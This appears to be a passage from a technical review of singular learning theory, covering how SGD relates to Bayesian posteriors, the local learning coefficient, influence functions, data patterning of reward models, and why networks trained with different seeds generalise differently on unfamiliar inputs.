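where a and b are whole numbers and a is larger than b. The loss is zero on both axes. Moving off the x₁-axis raises it in proportion to x₂^(2b), so λ is 1/(2b) there. On the x₂-axis λ is 1/(2a), which is lower, so the x₂-axis is the more degenerate of the two.

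Suppose the weights start on the x₁-axis. They jitter rapidly across the valley while drifting slowly along it. The valley's width is proportional to |x₁|^(−a/b), so it gets wider towards the origin. Random jitter therefore carries the weights towards the origin more often than away from it. Averaging over the fast motion gives

dx₁ = −(a/b)(1/x₁) dt + √2 dB

With a = 2 and b = 1, the pull towards the origin along the x₁-axis is 2 at a distance of 1, and 200 at a distance of 0.01. The weights are certain to reach the origin, and then they can't go back along the x₁-axis. On the x₂-axis the pull is only (b/a)(1/x₂), which is too weak to hold them at the origin, so they wander along that axis for ever. If a and b are equal, the weights stop at the origin.

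There is no barrier to cross, so this takes far less time than the crossings between basins in the third section. For a = 2 and b = 1, the average of x₁² falls at rate 2, and weights that start at a distance of 1 reach the origin in an average time of 1/2. In Larsson's scaling, that is 1/(2η²) steps at learning rate η, or 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

Larsson presents the two-weight calculation as a heuristic and proves a more limited result for general losses. It concerns Dirichlet forms, which are integrals that determine how a random process spreads. For Langevin dynamics the form is

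∫ ∇f·∇g exp(−βV) dx

where f and g are test functions of the weights. Larsson divides the zero-loss weights into sets with the same λ and m. For test functions that vanish near any more degenerate set, the rescaled forms converge to a limiting form on each set as β grows. Each limiting form defines a random process that stays in its set until it reaches a more degenerate one or leaves the region under study.

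Larsson does not prove that the weights themselves follow these processes in the limit, or that the processes on different sets join into one continuous path. The theorem also requires noise of equal strength in every direction, which suits SGLD better than SGD. Larsson leaves open the case of noise proportional to the Hessian, the usual approximation for batch noise. The loss must be real-analytic (equal to its power series near every point), which rules out ReLU networks. The theorem supports a preference for low coefficients only among solutions with the same loss. It doesn't establish how much higher the loss of a lower-coefficient solution can be before training stops favouring it.

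### SGD as diffusion through a porous material

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late part of training with ordinary SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where the low-loss weights correspond to the pores. In ordinary diffusion, the distance travelled grows as the square root of time t. They find that late in training the weights often move more slowly, with distance growing as t^s for some s below 1/2.

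They relate this exponent to the local learning coefficient by s = d/(2λ). Here d is the spectral dimension, which describes how fast the volume that SGD has visited grows. They then derive an effective diffusion strength

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d)

where ξ is the length scale over which the theory averages the fine structure of the loss surface. In a region where λ is roughly constant, the stationary density is proportional to exp(−L/D). This has the same form as a Gibbs distribution, but its temperature depends on λ. Raising it to the power nD and multiplying by the prior gives the Bayesian posterior for that region. Hennick and De Baerdemacker therefore describe the local steady state of SGD, "if it exists", as a tempered version of the posterior.

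To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks on a toy data set of two interlocking crescents of points. They used SGLD to approximate the posterior, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared how often SGD and SGLD ended in each cluster. SGD solutions fell in one cluster more often than the posterior samples did. Tempering with ξ = 0.5 brought the two distributions close to agreement, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. However, they chose ξ by checking how the mismatch between the theory and the SGD results changed with it. Agreement on one toy problem, after adjusting a free parameter, is weak evidence for the theory.

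The fitted value also raises a problem. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say that a low coefficient gives faster diffusion, but their formula gives this relation when ξ is above 1 and the reverse when ξ is below 1. At ξ = 0.5, D rises from 2 to 4 as 2λ/d rises from 3 to 4.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker have broader evidence for the slow movement of the weights. A power law closely fitted this movement in three small language models and three image classifiers. But the fit doesn't test the role of λ, because they calculate d from the measured exponent and λ. Their prediction that d is at most λ therefore holds whenever the exponent is at most 1/2, whatever λ is.

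### Forecasting when a copy head appears

The clearest successful forecast comes from a theory that calculates the posterior directly, without using λ. *Phase Transitions in Attention* studies copy heads, attention components that pass on the preceding token. In language models, a copy head is the first half of an induction head, a circuit that continues patterns seen earlier in the text.

The theory covers a one-layer network that has to output the preceding token at each position. Summing over all the weights that produce each attention pattern gives a posterior over patterns. With softmax attention, the standard kind, two patterns compete, one in which the network attends equally to every position and one in which it attends only to the preceding token. In the main example, the theory predicts that the most probable pattern switches suddenly from the first to the second at about 300 training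 sequences. This threshold grows roughly as ℓ log²ℓ, where ℓ is the sequence length, so going from 25 tokens to 50 should roughly triple the number of sequences required.

Networks trained with Adam and networks sampled with SGLD both switched close to the predicted threshold, across a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. The formula depends on the architecture, the noise level and the prior on the weights, but not on measurements of trained networks, so the threshold was not fitted to the results. The prediction is useful because the theory implies that a sudden switch of this kind gives no warning, so networks trained on fewer sequences would show no sign that copying was about to appear.

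The same work tests linear attention, a simplified form of attention, for which the theory predicts a more gradual change. Some of these networks ended in minima other than the lowest one, and the comparison with theory excludes those runs. The theory therefore predicted which pattern has the highest posterior probability, but not how often Adam would reach it. It also assumes very wide networks and strong regularisation.

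Göring and colleagues had more mixed results with a related theory. They tested it on sparse parity, a task in which the correct output depends on whether the number of 1s among a few relevant input bits is odd or even. They simplified the posterior of a two-layer network by letting each neuron respond only to the average effect of the others. The theory predicted roughly how many examples SGLD-trained networks needed to start picking out the relevant bits, but it greatly underestimated how much they improved after that.

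Göring and colleagues traced the gap to a self-reinforcing process. Neurons that start out slightly better aligned with the relevant bits get larger updates, which leave less for the other neurons to correct. They added this process to the theory by giving each input its own adjustable prior variance, and the new version matched the learning curves. The original theory predicted when learning would start, but it took a revision made after seeing the mismatch to fit what happened next.

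### Predicting the direction of change

Work based on the local learning coefficient (λ) has mostly predicted whether λ will rise or fall, but not when. An early example is a study by Zhongtian Chen and others (2023) of toy models of superposition, which are small autoencoders that store more features than they have hidden units. According to *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), the networks' moves between ways of encoding the features were consistent with Bayesian inference.

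Chen and others proposed the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, which holds that whenever training jumps from one plateau to another, the posterior switches between the same two regions at some number of examples. The hypothesis doesn't relate the number of training steps to the number of examples, and it doesn't imply that every switch in the posterior will show up in training.

Carroll and colleagues used the same idea to explain a pattern that others had observed. They trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences of inputs x and noisy outputs y. In each sequence, a hidden list of numbers, called the task, determined how y depended on x. Every task came from a fixed set of M tasks, so a network could succeed either by learning ridge regression, which works for any task, or by memorising the M tasks and inferring which one applied to the sequence.

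For between about 16 and 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and later moved towards memorisation. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a switch in which solution has the lower free energy. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but its coefficient should rise with the number of tasks. With few tasks, memorising should have a lower loss and coefficient, so it should win from the start. With more tasks, ridge regression should win at first and lose later.

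This explanation came after the observation, but it implied two trends that Carroll and colleagues could measure. The loss advantage of memorising should shrink as M grows, and the coefficient for memorising should rise past that of ridge regression at about the point where networks start to learn ridge regression first. They estimated the coefficients by sampling around the trained weights and found both trends, but the coefficient for memorising unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks.

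A larger discrepancy appeared at high M. The formula predicts that memorising must eventually win if it has any advantage in loss, because nL grows faster than log n. But networks trained on 362 or more tasks settled on ridge regression and never left it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have been too small, been trained too briefly, or lost their ability to change, or that training may follow a different rule from the posterior. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

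### Stages in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no labels, so the theory needs a different measure of error. Elliott and colleagues use regret, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the reward a policy earns. They define a posterior proportional to the prior times exp(−nG), where G is the estimated regret and n is the number of episodes. To estimate a policy's regret, they reweight each episode by how likely that policy would be to produce it, so they can use episodes from earlier policies.

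They prove that Watanabe's formula still holds near the best policies, with regret in place of loss. The main condition is that no single episode can do better than the best average result from its starting point. This is true, for example, if the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy. From the formula, they expect training to move in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Other researchers had already seen sudden steps in reinforcement learning, so the new prediction was that λ would rise at each one.

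To test it, they trained a convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. In some episodes the cheese was always in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Typical runs went through three policies:

- At first the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
- Later it headed for the corner, but passed through the cheese if it lay on the way.
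- In the end it went straight to the cheese.

Across 25 runs, the average estimates of λ were 28, 126 and 329 for these policies, as predicted. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these runs because they produced two jumps in the largest share of runs. Under some other settings, training skipped the middle policy. In every run, the estimate drifted down during the last stage even though the policy hardly changed. λ therefore depends on both what a policy does and how the weights represent it.

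Elliott and colleagues did not use the formula to predict at which step each jump would happen. They call the exact relation between their posterior and SGD an open problem. They also suggest that a simple but unsafe policy could beat a safe one in the same way.

### Grokking goes the other way

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only after much more training. Cullen and colleagues describe this as a move from a basin with a high λ, where the network memorises the data, to one with a lower λ, where it generalises. Both basins have almost no training loss. In the gridworld, λ changed in the opposite direction, rising as regret fell.

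The free energy formula can explain why the generalising basin has more posterior probability, but not why the network takes so long to reach it. If the two basins have equal loss, the one with the lower λ has more posterior probability at every large n, so the formula predicts no switch between them as n grows. The data set, and therefore n, is also fixed throughout grokking. Cullen and colleagues accept this. They use the theory only to rank the basins, and leave the timing to be explained by the optimiser's dynamics.

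They studied addition modulo a prime p, using two-layer networks that square the input to each hidden unit. For a network with K hidden units that has learned the general rule, they derive a learning coefficient of λ = K(3p − 1)/2, assuming the solution has no special structure. In experiments, the estimated coefficient of the final network rose linearly with both K and p, as the formula predicts. The formula predicts how λ depends on the architecture, but it doesn't predict which solution training reaches.

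The formulas do not establish the ranking of the basins. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, they give about 81,000 for the generalising solution and at most about 27,000 for the memorising one, the reverse of the expected order. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula assumes frozen hidden weights and counts only the output weights. The generalising number would also be lower if the network effectively used fewer hidden units, which Cullen and colleagues allow for.

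The evidence for the ranking therefore comes from measurement. Cullen and colleagues estimated λ from the training data alone, yet over 100 runs the estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums improved. This fits their account of grokking, but they did not use λ to predict when a given run would start to generalise.

### Does the theory explain why networks prefer simple functions?

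A low λ means that a solution has a lot of volume around it, but its function need not be simple in any ordinary sense. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Skalse argues that the theory therefore can't explain why neural networks generalise from limited data. A Bayesian learner's preferences depend on its prior and on the parameter-function map, and Skalse thinks the theory abstracts away from both. Skalse favours the explanation tested in the previous section, that simple functions take up most of the volume of weight space and SGD roughly samples by volume.

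Skalse supports the argument with a polynomial with 15 parameters. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to x⁴, whose coefficient is a product of five. Skalse says that, given the single data point (1, 1), this model favours x⁴ over the constant function 1, because more changes to the parameters leave x⁴ unaltered.

This example does not seem to work as intended. If there are enough inputs to tell the polynomials apart, the data fix five coefficients whichever function is true. Each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, even if it is a product equal to zero, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. With only the single data point, λ is 1/2 for both.

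Other examples do support Skalse's point. Take the model y = u + (1 + v³)x, with parameters u and v. A line of slope 1 has v = 0, where the squared error rises only as v⁶, so λ is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. A flat line has v = −1, where the error rises as the square of any change in v, so λ is 1. A Bayesian learner would favour the sloping line over the flat one if both fitted the data equally well. Writing the slope as v³ instead of 1 + v³ would reverse the preference, although the model could still represent the same lines.

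In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré replies that the theory does take the map from parameters to distributions into account, which is why Skalse's choice of map affects the result at all. He is right, since λ depends on the map. But the theory has no general rule for which functions have a low λ under a neural network's map, so researchers have to calculate or measure λ for each architecture and solution, as Cullen and colleagues did.

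In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet says the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, but agrees that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse accepts this as an exact statement of the criticism, and agrees with another commenter that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks. Murfet and Skalse both think the theory is more promising for explaining sudden changes during training.

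Skalse also doubts that results about unlimited data apply to real networks. If two valleys of constant width cross, a random walk along them spends little time at the crossing, even though it is the most singular point. In Larsson's example, the weights tend towards the crossing only because the valley widens towards it. A real-analytic loss guarantees this widening, but a loss built from ReLU units may not.

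*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a similar concern about scale. The theory's formulas are correct in the limit of infinite data, but a realistic model might need an enormous amount of data to approach it, so researchers have to find out for which problems and at what scales the predictions hold. Suppose the loss in one direction is 0.000001w² + w⁴. Because of the w² term, this direction adds 1/2 to λ in the limit. But the w⁴ term is larger until the excess loss falls below 10⁻¹², so with fewer than about a trillion examples, the direction behaves as if it added only 1/4.

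## Can sampling around one trained model predict how its behaviour will change?

Samples of the weights around one trained model can often show which way its behaviour will move if the training data change. They show how far it will move less reliably, and they contain no information about other solutions that training might have reached.

Researchers turned to local sampling because they cannot sample the whole posterior of a large network. The local posterior adds a penalty for moving away from the trained weights w*:

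p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T − γ|w − w*|²/2)

The number γ sets the strength of the penalty. SGLD samples from this distribution with its usual update plus a pull back towards w*:

new w = w − (ε/2)[ĝ(w)/T + γ(w − w*)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε

The pull towards the trained weights stops the sampler from drifting far along flat valleys. In a completely flat direction, the weights' standard deviation is 1/√γ, or 0.01 at γ = 10,000. The sampler only has to explore one neighbourhood, so it doesn't need to cross the barriers that make global mixing slow. SGLD produces the samples, so it doesn't matter at this stage whether SGD has a Gibbs distribution. That becomes relevant when someone uses the samples to predict what a new training run will do.

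### The response formula

Suppose a change in the training data adds a small amount h of some function D(w) to the loss. If the change gives one example more weight, D is the loss on that example. Let φ(w) be any behaviour we can measure, such as the loss on a test question. Its average over the local posterior is

⟨φ⟩ = ∫ φ exp(−(L + hD)/T − γ|w − w*|²/2) dw / Z

where Z is the same integral without φ. Differentiating with respect to h brings a factor of −D/T into both integrals. The upper integral contributes −⟨φD⟩/T, and Z contributes +⟨φ⟩⟨D⟩/T. At h = 0 this gives

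d⟨φ⟩/dh = −(1/T)(⟨φD⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨D⟩) = −(1/T) Cov(φ, D)

If φ and D tend to rise together among the samples, their covariance is positive. Adding D to the loss makes samples with a high D less likely, so in that case the average of φ falls. One set of samples, drawn with the original loss, is enough to forecast the change for any D.

For example, take a single weight with loss 2w² at temperature 0.01 and no penalty. Its variance is 0.01/4 = 0.0025. Let φ = 3w and D = 2w. Their covariance is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, so φ should change at a rate of −0.015/0.01 = −1.5. At h = 0.01, φ should therefore fall by 0.015. The new loss, 2w² + 0.02w, has its minimum at w = −0.005, where φ = −0.015, which agrees with the forecast.

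Adding a penalty with γ = 400 reduces the variance to 1/(400 + 400) = 0.00125, which halves the forecast. Retraining involves no such penalty, so the forecast would be half the true change. The penalty shrinks forecasts most in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

An influence function estimates how a quantity φ computed from a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. The classical version is −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ, where ℓ is the loss on the example and H is the Hessian of the total training loss. In neural networks H usually has no inverse, because the curvature is zero in some directions, so practitioners add a constant to the curvature in every direction before inverting H.

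In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) replace this calculation with the covariance under the local posterior. In a bowl-shaped basin, the leading term of their formula is the classical formula with γ as the added constant. The covariance also includes effects that slopes and curvatures at a single point miss.

Kreer and colleagues checked the forecasts by retraining ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million weights, 100 times on random subsets of a set of small photographs. For each subset, they predicted the losses on 10,000 test images and calculated the rank correlation with the actual losses. Their method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical formula. It was slightly better on small subsets and slightly worse on large ones, and both methods beat two simpler baselines. However, the scores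 varied a lot when they repeated the experiment with new random seeds. They conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples.

The method did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, 100 times on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia passages. The correlation was 0.110 for the Bayesian method, 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for GradSim, which only takes the dot product of two gradients. The Bayesian result was the best from a wide search over sampler settings, and they attribute the low correlation to the difficulty of sampling.

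On Pythia-2.8B, which is 200 times larger, the method linked words with their translations, such as "She" and the French "elle". It was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for the largest models. Retraining at that scale was too expensive, so these links are plausible but untested as predictions of what retraining would do.

### Finding structure inside a network

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the response formula to parts of a network. They vary the weights of one attention head, hold all the others fixed, and measure how much the loss rises. The head's *susceptibility* is the rate, divided by 1/T, at which this increase in loss changes as the training data shift towards something else, such as computer code. Susceptibility can also be calculated for a single token. After subtracting the head's average, a negative value suggests that the head helps to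 predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it makes the prediction worse.

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 heads of a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights. One shared pattern explained 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second, so the heads responded in nearly the same way to most tokens. The remaining variation still separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others. Baker and colleagues checked their results against circuits identified in earlier work, but did not test them by retraining the model on shifted data.

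A later study, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), did include retraining. It examines a transformer that models percolation, in which random connections form on a lattice. The susceptibilities indicated which physical conditions would give the most informative data for learning a task, and retraining on differently sampled data supported this.

### Choosing data to produce a wanted change

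Let χ be a table of susceptibilities, with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each training example. A small change dq in the weight given to each example then changes the measured quantities by

dμ = χ dq / T

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse this calculation by choosing the change dμ they want and solving for dq. There are usually far more examples than measured quantities, so many solutions exist, and Wang and Murfet take the smallest.

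Wang and Murfet's first test used the same kind of 3-million-weight transformer. They used the susceptibilities to identify tokens that complete a repeated sequence, multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new models with each factor. With a factor of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With a factor of 4, they formed sooner, and models often had three instead of one or two. The forecast was correct but not demanding, since training is unlikely to produce a circuit for predicting tokens that are excluded from the loss.

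In a second, harder test, small transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a network could get a perfect training score either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets of each type. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise the local learning coefficient of one solution more than that of the other. If both solutions have equal loss, this should make the first one less probable under the posterior.

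They then trained 100 networks on each of three data sets and tested them on the left-out strings, which only the nesting rule classifies correctly. Average accuracy was 31 per cent with the original data, 0.4 per cent with strings added to disfavour nesting, and 50 per cent with strings added to disfavour counting. Accuracy moved in the intended direction both times, but the strings added to disfavour counting should have raised the coefficient for counting, and they lowered it for both rules, by more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula about infinitesimal changes.

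This comes close to predicting which solution training will reach, but it required networks that had already learned each rule. It also assumes that SGD favours the same solutions as the posterior, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis.

### Patterning a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried the method on a reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that reinforcement learning can improve them. Reward models often give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. This one started from Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion weights, and learned from 74,508 pairs of answers, each with one marked as better.

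The measured quantities were the losses on three parts of a benchmark called RM-Bench. In the easy part the correct answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one, in the normal part the styles match, and in the hard part the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Wang and colleagues looked for weights that would raise the easy loss and lower the other two, then retrained with five random seeds:

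| Accuracy (per cent) | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 |

The gain of 14.2 points on the hard part is similar to the best published result of SteerRM, a rival method that suppresses formatting features inside the network, although that result was for a different model. Weighting the pairs by length alone worked far worse. The pair weights that produced the 14.2-point gain also improved hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

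After retraining, accuracy on harmless requests that a model should answer fell by 44 points in the easy part. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal. The method had given these pairs little weight or reversed which answer counted as better. Resetting their weights to 1 recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy without reducing the gain on the hard part.

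These results show that the formula can find a useful direction for changing the data. They don't confirm its numerical forecasts, because the changes were so large that the predicted shifts in loss were about as big as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues chose the target and the strength of the intervention by trying several, and looked at both benchmarks while doing so. Normal accuracy also fell slightly, although the target included a lower normal loss. The sampling alone took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

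### Testing samplers against known answers

A forecast can fail because the formula doesn't apply or because the samples are wrong. Hitchcock and Hoogland test the samples separately, using deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have worked out the exact local learning coefficient. A sampler estimates the coefficient as

(average loss of the samples − loss at w*) / T

In a bowl with d directions, each direction adds T/2 to the average loss, so this gives d/2, the correct value. The benchmark includes the most degenerate solutions, where the coefficient is as low as possible, in networks with up to about 100 million weights. It includes more typical solutions only in networks with up to about 10,000 weights, because their exact coefficients are harder to calculate.

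Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers. Each had an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two versions that rescale each weight's step, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range and more often ranked solutions in the correct order. Plain SGLD's estimates were too low at the most degenerate solutions, while the two rescaled versions gave estimates that were too high at typical ones.

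Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version of SGLD partly because it fails visibly when the step size is too large. In a four-layer language model, where nobody knows the true coefficients, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate numbers without warning.

Existing theorems do not explain why any of these samplers work. The gradient of a deep linear network grows faster than the convergence theorems for SGLD generally allow (see the third section). The penalty doesn't remove this growth, but it probably keeps the sampler away from the regions where the growth causes trouble. Hitchcock and Hoogland leave open what determines how far the samples spread in practice.

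The benchmark tests only the average loss. The response formula needs covariances between losses, which a sampler could get wrong even if its average is right.

### How local are the samples?

In large language models, the penalty may not keep the samples close enough to the trained model. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined samples around Pythia-1B. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the penalty.

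Neither kind of sample is much use for forecasting. Samples whose predictions have changed describe models other than the trained one. If the penalty dominates, the weights spread equally in every direction, and the covariance between two losses is roughly the dot product of their gradients divided by γ. The Bayesian influence function then reduces to GradSim and contains no information about curvature.

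Ji and colleagues avoided this by changing one component at a time, within a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. During training, changes in the average curvature of a component's loss correlated with changes in how much the model relied on that component to match brackets, typically at 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. They tested reliance by intervening on the components, for example by removing their outputs, so the result supports a link between local geometry and behaviour but doesn't forecast the results of retraining.

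The local posterior also changes during training, so *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) doesn't treat influence scores from different checkpoints as directly comparable. A score calculated at the end of training may be a poor measure of an example's influence early on, when training could still have led to a different solution.

In the two-basin example from the first section, a local forecast can miss a change completely. At temperature 0.01, the narrow basin holds about 13 per cent of the probability. Suppose new data raise the loss everywhere in the wide basin by 0.001. With samples from both basins, the response formula correctly predicts that the narrow basin's share will rise to 13.8 per cent. If the loss rises by 0.05 instead, the formula predicts 68 per cent, while the true share is 96 per cent. Samples taken only from the wide basin predict no change in either case, because D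 is the same for all of them and so its covariance with any behaviour is zero. A developer who retrained on the new data could therefore end up with a model from the narrow basin, even though local samples around the old model predicted no change.

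## Does a distribution over weights fix behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

A distribution over weights fixes the response to an unfamiliar input only if nearly all the probable networks respond the same way. Training makes these networks agree on inputs that resemble the training data. On other inputs, whether they agree depends on the prior and the architecture, and networks that give the same outputs on the training data can give opposite answers.

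Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, describe a case in which the data have no influence at all. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels of every image are black, so the network receives them as zeros. A first-layer weight w attached to a corner pixel only ever multiplies zero, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, its posterior is simply its prior:

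p(w | data) = p(w)

More images with black corners would not change this. Suppose 100 pixels are always black in training and each of their weights has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. If a camera fault turns all 100 pixels white, with value 1, they add a random amount with standard deviation 0.1 × √100 = 1 to the input of every hidden unit. Somebody who knew the posterior exactly could predict that networks would give different outputs for such images, but not what any one network would output.

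### Averaging over the posterior can make things worse

These random contributions don't cancel when a Bayesian prediction averages over many networks with ReLU units. The units pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, so random inputs raise their average output.

The usual alternative to Bayesian averaging is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density. SGD with weight decay approximates it. The MAP solution's weights for the black pixels are zero, so changing the colour of those pixels doesn't affect its predictions. On ordinary photographs, a Bayesian average of ResNet-20 image classifiers was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the Bayesian average was 44 per cent accurate and the MAP solution was 69 per cent accurate.

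Izmailov and colleagues trace the problem to linear dependencies in the training inputs, of which black pixels are a special case. If two pixels always have the same brightness, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the prior determines the difference. A new prior with little variance in such directions made the Bayesian average more robust. The Bayesian average sometimes beats the MAP solution, as it did when they tested classifiers on photographs from a different collection, but an ensemble of ten separately trained networks did better still.

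The black pixels also show why the difference between SGD and Langevin dynamics can matter more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. The gradient for a weight attached to one of these pixels is zero in every batch, so SGD adds no noise to it and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Langevin dynamics adds noise to every weight, so this weight's distribution stays as wide as the prior. The two methods could therefore make the same predictions on every image with black corners but different predictions when the corners are bright.

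### Two rules that fit the same data

Networks that have learned different rules can also behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In the bracket task from the previous section, some of Wang and Murfet's networks learned to check the nesting, while most only counted the brackets.

Suppose that for some task the posterior gives one rule a probability of 70 per cent and another 30 per cent, and that training follows the posterior exactly. In 100 runs, about 70 networks should learn the likelier rule, and the number will usually fall between 61 and 79. An experiment could refute this prediction. But any single network will follow one rule or the other, and predicting the likelier one will be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

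The problem grows with the number of ambiguities. If a model faces 20 independent ambiguities of this kind, the most likely overall behaviour is to take the 70 per cent option every time, which has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. Someone who predicted this would get 14 of the 20 behaviours right on average, but all 20 in only about one run in 1,250. Even if each ambiguity had only a 1 per cent chance of resolving to a harmful option, about 18 per cent of runs would produce a model with at least one harmful behaviour.

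This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If a single choice of rule settled all 20 questions, the most likely profile would have a probability of 70 per cent, and one well-chosen test would show which profile a given model had. We therefore need to know how strongly different behaviours are correlated across training runs to judge how predictable behaviour is.

### Reruns that differ only in their random seed

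Researchers can measure this variation by repeating training with different random seeds. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs all began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

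On new examples of the kind used in training, accuracy ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Results were reasonably consistent in five of six main categories of test sentences. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and others later found that the models that handled the swapped sentences relatively well and those that failed lay in separate basins of the loss surface.

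In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a conflict between the training data and the desired behaviour, where a bad shortcut improves performance on the training data and every run should learn it. When the procedure is underspecified, some runs learn the shortcut and others don't, because models perform equally well on that data with or without it.

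Researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-50 50 times, each with a different random seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on altered ones. Ten versions of a model that detects eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data.

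Language models showed the same pattern in their use of stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then measured how closely each fine-tuned model's associations between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although every model scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the similarity task.

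### Outcomes that fall into separate groups

An average over seeds can describe a model that training almost never produces. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary. With 80 seeds per setting, six-layer networks split into a large group that applied the correct rule to nearly all new sentences and a smaller group that almost never did.

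Individual networks with more layers behaved more consistently, but they still differed from one another. Most three-layer networks applied neither rule reliably, so their accuracy clustered around 70 per cent. Adding sentences that favoured the correct rule led more networks to learn it, but some still learned the simpler rule even when every sentence that distinguished the two rules favoured the correct one.

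In another experiment, the variation between models disappeared when the training data included more relevant examples. Zhao and colleagues reset part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the data, some models learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. With more than 20 per cent, all of them learned the format. A model three times as large learned it consistently at 10 per cent. Training loss did not reveal the split, because its values across seeds formed a single smooth cluster. Extra data helped here because every added question showed the required format, whereas the grammar examples never showed which rule was right.

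A network's architecture can determine which rules it is able to learn. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers on the bracket task, all with at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could learn either nesting or counting, depending on the seed and settings. Weight decay made nesting more common with two layers and counting more common with three, so a general preference for simple functions would not be enough to predict which rule a network learns.

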